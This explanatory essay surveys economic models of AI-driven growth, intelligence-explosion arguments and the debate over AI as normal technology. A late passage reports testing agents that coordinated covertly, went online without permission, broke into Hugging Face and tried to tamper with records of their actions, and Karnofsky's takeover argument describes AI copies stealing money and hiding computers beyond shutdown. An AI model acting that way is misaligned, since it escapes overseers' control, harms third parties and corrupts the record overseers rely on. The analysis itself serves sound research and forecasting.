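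With σ this low, even an unlimited amount of a task raises GDP surprisingly little. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that free, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Infinite amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by only 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's later article gives a rise of 19% when cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, which matches the formula with σ at 0.2.

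These gains are much smaller than the doubling in the table because the calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged and assumes that the cognitive workers AI displaces don't become nurses or electricians. If they did, the gain would be considerably larger. The figures therefore fairly describe a sudden change, but they are too pessimistic as a forecast for several decades, because people would retrain and new workers would choose different jobs.

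*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, simulates an economy in which investment in AI leads to automation and the extra output pays for further investment. Its default σ is much higher, at about 0.61, and comes from a review that found elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 for the economy as a whole. If Jones and Tonetti are right that such estimates overstate σ, this default is too high. If AI made a third of all tasks free and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 87% with Epoch's value, but by less than 20% with σ at 0.3.

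### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, AI costs nothing to run. Real firms automate a task once AI becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so they save almost nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti find that the gains come later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital).

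Computing costs matter most when AI does nearly all tasks. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks but, because chips are expensive, supplies only ten times as much of each as people did before. With σ at 0.5, output rises tenfold, instead of the hundredfold possible with unlimited computing. If AI takes over half of all tasks with the same tenfold supply, output rises by a factor of 3.3 instead of 4. The hardest tasks may also be far more expensive to automate. In its GATE model, Epoch AI assumes that matching a worker at the hardest task takes a billion times as much computation as at the easiest.

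The need for more capital mostly delays the gains from AI. A million AI architects are of little use without cranes, factories and buildings. If capital accounts for 35% of production, as in GATE, a tenfold increase in effective labour multiplies output by only about 4.5 until the capital stock grows. Investment can supply the rest of the gain, but rapid investment is expensive because suppliers need time to expand.

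Land and natural resources can limit output permanently. If they account for 10% of production, ten times as much labour and capital raises output only about eightfold, and the shortfall grows as the economy expands. GATE can include such a limit but leaves it out by default. It also caps total computation according to how much heat the Earth could tolerate, but this cap is so high that electricity supply would probably limit computation first. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists electricity among the constraints the model doesn't fully capture.

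Regulation can limit *f*. The law might require human judges, for example, no matter how good AI became at judging. If such rules reserved 5% of tasks for people, output could rise at most twentyfold with σ close to 0, or 400-fold with σ at 0.5. If firms adopted AI slowly, the same gain would be spread over more years.

Some omissions make the model's growth estimates too low. It leaves out new inventions other than AI, although AI might speed up research in medicine, materials or energy. People might also find valuable new work, as they have after earlier waves of automation. But if tasks are complements, an extra *essential* task could become another bottleneck, so new work doesn't automatically raise output.

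### Estimates from a rounding error to an explosion

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of this range comes from disagreement about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon.

The best-known low estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu. His 2024 paper found that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to the summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). He thought that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. In the task model, this means that *f* is small and the saving on each task is modest.

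Acemoglu's result doesn't conflict with the table, because he wasn't asking what would happen if AI did most human work. It also depends on his judgement calls. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them that same year and put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. The most outdated part of his argument concerns AI's reliability, because models have improved a lot since 2024.

Newer estimates of this kind are still modest. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which estimates that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth over a decade by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the most exposed countries. A 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model is that AI will raise the level of GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The upper OECD figure would be a substantial boost for a rich country, but none of these estimates comes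 close to a new industrial revolution.

Higher growth estimates generally assume that AI replaces workers. RAND estimated that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average if AI were fully autonomous and could replace people completely than if it only assisted them. RAND presents this as an upper bound that depends on safe and successful deployment.

Tom Davidson made the case for *explosive* growth, usually defined as more than 30% a year, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Potlogea and Ho explain the mechanism in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). An economy can't quickly double its human workforce, but it can add AI workers by building more computers. In many growth models, doubling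 both labour and capital more than doubles output, partly because more workers also produce more ideas. The extra output then pays for an even larger AI workforce. Even if doubling both only doubled output, AI labour might multiply fast enough to push growth above 30%.

These odds are conditional on AI that can do nearly everything, but GATE suggests that narrower AI could have the same effect. In its default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho also tried less favourable assumptions, in which displaced workers never change tasks, investors doubt that full automation is possible and AI developers capture only part of the value they create. With 40% of tasks automated, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the 20th century.

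The simple model is consistent with much of this, because growth depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent. GATE starts with about 10% of tasks automated. With GATE's value of σ and a fixed stock of capital, raising that share to 30% increases output by about 50% in total. An economy growing at 20% a year would achieve that increase in a little over two years. GATE's growth continues because its default run assumes that AI goes on to automate everything. Growth can therefore be fast at 30% automation, but it would not stay fast for long if automation stopped there.

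There are also good reasons to doubt that growth will be as fast as GATE predicts. Its default prediction is 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, while OpenAI's Stargate project had commitments of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that this might show how badly the world is underinvesting, but concede that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. One likely problem is how it handles robotics. Epoch AI says that GATE lets software without a body replace people at every task, including physical ones. This removes the bottleneck that would probably last longest. Epoch AI doesn't treat GATE's output as its own forecast.

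### Slow acceleration or fast?

Jones and Tonetti's simulation includes the feedback that explosive-growth models rely on, in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation, but growth still accelerates slowly. Jones (2026), in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave updated results for two cases. If automation by AI follows past trends, income per person in 2060 is only 15% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

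In the March 2026 version of the faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That result is unrealistic because the model leaves out limits on energy and materials. In the slower case, it makes almost no difference for about 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the last few percent of tasks, but for decades the pace of automation matters more.

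However, AI may not follow the historical pace. Earlier machines took over tasks one at a time, and each task needed its own invention. A system that can learn almost any task might take over many at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, makes this argument and predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, σ would matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would be constraints such as energy rather than human workers. It also predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

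The post's criticism of extrapolating from the past is fair, but its date has much weaker support. It cites rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks and claims that this will carry over to physical work, but supports that claim with only a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. Handling a wide range of objects in a demonstration is easier than rewiring an old building safely for less than an electrician would charge. If robots can do such work as soon as the post predicts, Jones and Tonetti's faster case could be too slow. If that takes until the 2040s, AI might do almost all office work for years while growth stays within the range that rich countries have already seen.

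Growth figures could also miss some of AI's most important effects. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might give people decades more healthy life, which could matter more to them than any rise in GDP. AI could also cause harm before broad automation. Jones points out in a working paper that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system, even though that AI would leave most bottlenecks in place.

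## Does the largest change depend on superintelligence?

Economic models of automation mostly treat AI as an extra worker. According to a much older argument, AI's most important job is AI research. If AI systems could improve AI as well as people do, each generation might take less time to build the next, and superintelligence might follow within years or even months. People who hold this view expect the largest changes to come from those later systems, so they care more about when AI will automate AI research than about how many office jobs it can do.

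### From Good's argument to AI 2027

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

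"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that a shortage of something else, such as data or computing power, may stall progress.

Good's argument started with a machine that already outdid people at everything. Later versions require only AI that does AI research about as well as people do. Such a system might be mediocre at law or medicine, so AI narrower than AGI could lead to superintelligence.

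The best-known recent version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It has four milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the same for all the cognitive work in AI research, including the choice of experiments.
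- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- *Artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The scenario puts the first milestone in early 2027 and the last around the end of that year, though those dates have since been revised more than once. Progress speeds up because the systems that reach one milestone do most of the work towards the next. At first, the scenario's fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research. The larger gains come once AI can also decide which research ideas to try.

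The step from the third milestone to the fourth depends on research ability carrying over to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this would happen automatically. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but much more slowly at tasks with no quick test of success. Progress on the easily checked tasks could be enough to accelerate AI research. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields changed little, which would fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

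### When would progress speed up?

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to work out when such a loop would accelerate. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers a case in which AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so progress can come only from better software. This test is deliberately strict, since real companies would keep buying chips. But new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a developer can use better software almost immediately.

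Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In an example from Eth and Davidson, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months and progress is slowing down, but if it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is speeding up.

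The general version uses a number *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. It works as follows:

1. Software quality *S* depends on cumulative research *I*, so that S is proportional to I^r.
2. Doubling S therefore means multiplying I by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of S also doubles the amount of research done per month.
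4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that *r* stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
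| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Even with *r* at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today with the help of new hardware. So a loop that fizzles out could still bring a year of rapid progress, starting from systems that can already do AI research.

Any explosion would eventually end, because *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit is.

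### What is r?

Researchers can estimate *r* from past human work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, using the number of researchers to measure effort. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

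They raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and the researchers in the model would not. The adjustments are rough, and the final range allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research effort and software progress are very imperfect. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields, and much of the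 work inside companies may never appear in a paper.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these estimates to calculate that progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, if nothing else slowed it down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, are among the paper's 22 authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

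One of their inputs looks too generous. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. But their calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in pace when huge numbers of automated researchers first start work.

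In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. A reader on LessWrong objected that many of the inputs were guesses, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence. The objection is reasonable, but the paper is still useful for showing which guesses matter.

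### Would computing power run out first?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of them might have to wait for computing power.

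This is the bottleneck problem again, with σ now measuring how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily. In another model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems, they cannot, and a shortage of computing power would hold back progress however many researchers there were.

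The two models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. If they do, more efficient algorithms don't solve the problem. These algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let developers train more powerful systems, which then need larger experiments.

Eth and Davidson think small experiments may often be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods, such as better prompts, that need little computing power.

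But some discoveries bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings fairly small gains unless developers have a lot of computing power. Researchers made such discoveries while their supply of computing power was growing quickly, so the historical estimates of *r* are probably too high for a fixed supply. This is the best reason to doubt an explosion from software alone. There isn't enough data available to resolve the question, but companies could help by publishing how much they spend on experiments, researchers and AI agents.

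Training time is less of an obstacle. Large training runs can take three months or more, which would delay each new generation of models, but developers could use some efficiency gains to shorten the runs instead of training larger models.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's researchers, shows how quickly AI is taking over parts of their work. In March, agents working without help could complete 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they could complete 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

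Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks people chose to give the agents.

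People still come up with most of the good ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of those who worked on the main training stage said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

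OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, the agents multiply a team's output by about 1.7, which is a large effect but far from automating the team.

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how helpful AI must be before progress can sustain itself without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

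- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much AI's abilities improve when algorithms do
- how much more research gets done when AI's abilities improve

Progress feeds itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the second at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The third must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

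Cunningham and colleagues think the actual productivity gain per point is 9% at most. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, the gain is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the threshold is also uncertain. The threshold would fall to about 10% if the first quantity were 1.5, which is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

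The models' overall rate of improvement doesn't yet show a dramatic change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers are running far more agents than they were in the spring, so either the extra agents help less than one would expect from how many there are, or their work hasn't reached finished models yet.

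### What do researchers and forecasters expect?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself this way, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most common limit mentioned, coming up in 11 interviews.

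Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one by one. Sceptics answered that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot.

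The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the topic.

Forecasters gave lower odds of a sharp acceleration. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. These figures are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, which assumes that AI has already automated AI research. The pilot participants also had to consider whether that would happen in time.

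The fourth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), ran in November and December 2025. It asked about things that should change if AI research were accelerating, such as progress on hard programming problems. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on one programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

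That was a bad miss, but the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Panellists' other forecasts were also fairly moderate. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in 2025. If AI were about to take over most of these companies' research, one might expect a larger rise. Panellists were not asked for the probability of an intelligence explosion, so LEAP gives only indirect evidence of their views on one.

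### Would most of the value come from research?

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argue that AI will matter more through broad automation than through research. Their Epoch AI post, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, responds to industry leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who tend to describe AI's benefits in terms of scientific discovery.

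Barnett and Erdil calculate that research and development has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. They argue that putting AI to work in every job could therefore raise growth even if science advanced no faster.

Barnett and Erdil also think research is hard to automate. Besides reasoning, researchers keep track of a project for months, use many kinds of information and decide for themselves what to do next. They argue that an AI with all these abilities could do most other jobs too, and that automating those jobs would be worth much more than automating research. In that case, AI would not transform science before it changed the rest of the economy.

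The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of human researchers has never grown a thousandfold in a few years. If AI made such an increase possible, research could contribute much more to growth. Chan and colleagues also give good reasons why AI research might be automated early. Nearly all of it happens on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies understand the work better than any other job. OpenAI's figures fit this view to some extent, though they show agents failing most often at some of the engineering that should be easiest to check.

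Barnett and Erdil are more persuasive about what happens once AI leaves the laboratory. A superintelligent AI would still need factories, robots and power stations to do most physical work, and the gains would come from using it across the economy. Their claim is also compatible with superintelligence, and one of them expects AI to eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain. The dispute is over whether the largest economic change requires superintelligence. If they are right, AI only about as capable as people could bring growth on the scale of the industrial revolution.

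### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Karnofsky similarly argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than a capable person, because there could be so many copies of it. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so by his estimate, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

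If those copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they would be like a hostile country with that many people. They could earn or steal money, develop technology, recruit human allies and set up computers where nobody could switch them off. People already do all of these things.

A more recent calculation gives a smaller number. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. The computers could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation than current systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought. In that case,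 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until the AI became more efficient.

Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to work together against people. There has been one small example of this, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

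These agents were far from superintelligent and far from taking over anything. OpenAI could still shut down the service it used for training and restart it with tighter restrictions. A much larger group of agents with copies on other people's computers would be harder to stop. This route to catastrophe requires something like AGI rather than superintelligence, but it gives little reason to think that narrow AI would be enough.

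### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without an intelligence explosion or a hostile AI. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and governments listen to citizens partly because citizens pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the people who run firms and governments have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

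This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that relies on slow human officials may fall behind its rivals. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that make most of their money from AI could lobby for laws that let AI do more. Each decision might look sensible to the person making it, even if almost nobody would have chosen the final result.

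This process has no capability threshold. An AI only has to be better or cheaper than the person it replaces in a particular role, and the effects build up one role at a time. Many separate services could have the same effect as a single general system. Together they would still have to cover much of the economy and government, so the argument doesn't apply to AI that is good at only a few things.

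The argument is mostly theoretical, and its weakest point is the link between being useful and being looked after. Rich countries support many people who don't work, including children and pensioners, although those people have relatives who work, and pensioners can vote. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

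## Could highly capable AI change society only slowly?

Forecasts of rapid change usually assume that people will put highly capable AI to work soon after it exists. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think putting it to work will take decades, even if the technology improves very quickly. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It has become a widely discussed alternative to scenarios like *AI 2027*.

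Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI might matter as much as electricity or an industrial revolution. He and Kapoor therefore expect AI to be transformative eventually, but they disagree with people who expect it to transform the world within a year or two.

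### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor think people confuse progress in AI methods with progress in using them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan divided the process of getting from methods to use into four stages, with software engineering as his example.

| Stage | In software engineering | What can slow it down |
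|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Shortages of computing power or new ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | Unreliable systems, unwritten knowledge |
| Early adoption | Engineers learn which ways of using agents work | Habits and lack of practice |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise, perhaps making their own software instead of buying it | Laws, institutions and the need for many people to change together |

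He thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

Turning methods into products can be slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand testing only as fast as they could do so safely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much important work to be more like driving than chess. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

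Good test results can hide these problems. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide. GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam is also weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam tests knowledge of the subject more than the skills lawyers use with clients.

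### Why electric factories took 40 years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine but kept the rest, and they gained little. The large gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the machines in the order of production. That required new buildings, new ways of hiring and training workers, and a lot of experimentation. The benefits took nearly 40 years from Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics.

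Narayanan applies this to the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. A firm that gives an agent a clerk's old job may be making the same mistake as the owner who swapped one engine for another.

The comparison with electrification is more convincing about what firms will have to do than about how long it will take. Factory owners had to wait for power stations and put up new buildings, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. Anthropic (2025) lists this among the reasons for AI's rapid uptake, and adds that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training. Reorganising an office could still take years, but possibly far fewer than 40.

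### Is "superintelligence" a useful concept?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" helps anyone predict AI's effects. They argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which to rank mice, people and machines. They care more about *power*, the ability to change one's environment, which people get largely from their tools. With modern tools, humans can alter the planet's climate, though their biology is much the same as that of their distant ancestors.

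So the right comparison is between AI and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks on which AI could far surpass such people. Chess is one, because fast calculation is decisive. They think that in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

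*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), compares this to arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because size has several dimensions. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The reply also points out that the best human forecasting has kept improving, from pundits to superforecasters and then to teams with better software. Anyone who had declared one of these the limit would have been wrong.

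In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought the limit was fixed. Better data and tools, including AI, can improve human forecasts too. They claim only that large amounts of computation don't give a machine the decisive advantage in forecasting that they give it in chess.

The AI Futures Project is right that a concept can be vague in close cases and still be useful in extreme ones. Comparing AI with people who use AI still makes sense, but only while the people add something. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human players eventually made their programs play worse. If the same happens in most cognitive work, a team of people and AI will be no more capable than the AI alone, and the people will have much less power than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

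### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The AI Futures Project also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, when the most eager ones will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. General systems are easy to bring into work because people can consult them as they would a junior colleague.

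Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like this exaggerate how much has changed. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently asked different questions, and both are now old. But the disagreement shows that the share of people who "use AI" reveals little about what they use it for.

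A stronger reply is that sufficiently general AI could do much of the integration itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI might read a firm's files, question its staff, rewrite its software and train its employees. The AI Futures Project argues that because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, the decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently AI learns from experience. If future systems learned as efficiently as people, they could pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge about as fast as a new employee.

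This would remove many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but not those caused by the need for permission or agreement. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to reduce these delays too, by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is more speculative than expecting it to write good software.

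Competition is another reason to expect rapid adoption, since a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. But firms that move too quickly can lose out too. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Competition can also spread a technology without making anyone better off. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read. Competition is therefore a better reason to expect fast adoption than to expect fast economic growth.

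The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users, face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. Their case for slow change therefore covers only the civilian economy, and an army that fears falling behind a rival might not wait for decades of careful reorganisation.

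### Where the two camps agree

The two groups agreed on more than they expected. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. They published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk that November.

Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By this they mean systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, firms will hand over tasks to AI gradually, and displaced workers will probably be able to move to other tasks. They also agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". It would learn new tasks better than people could, so displaced workers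 would have no other tasks to move to.

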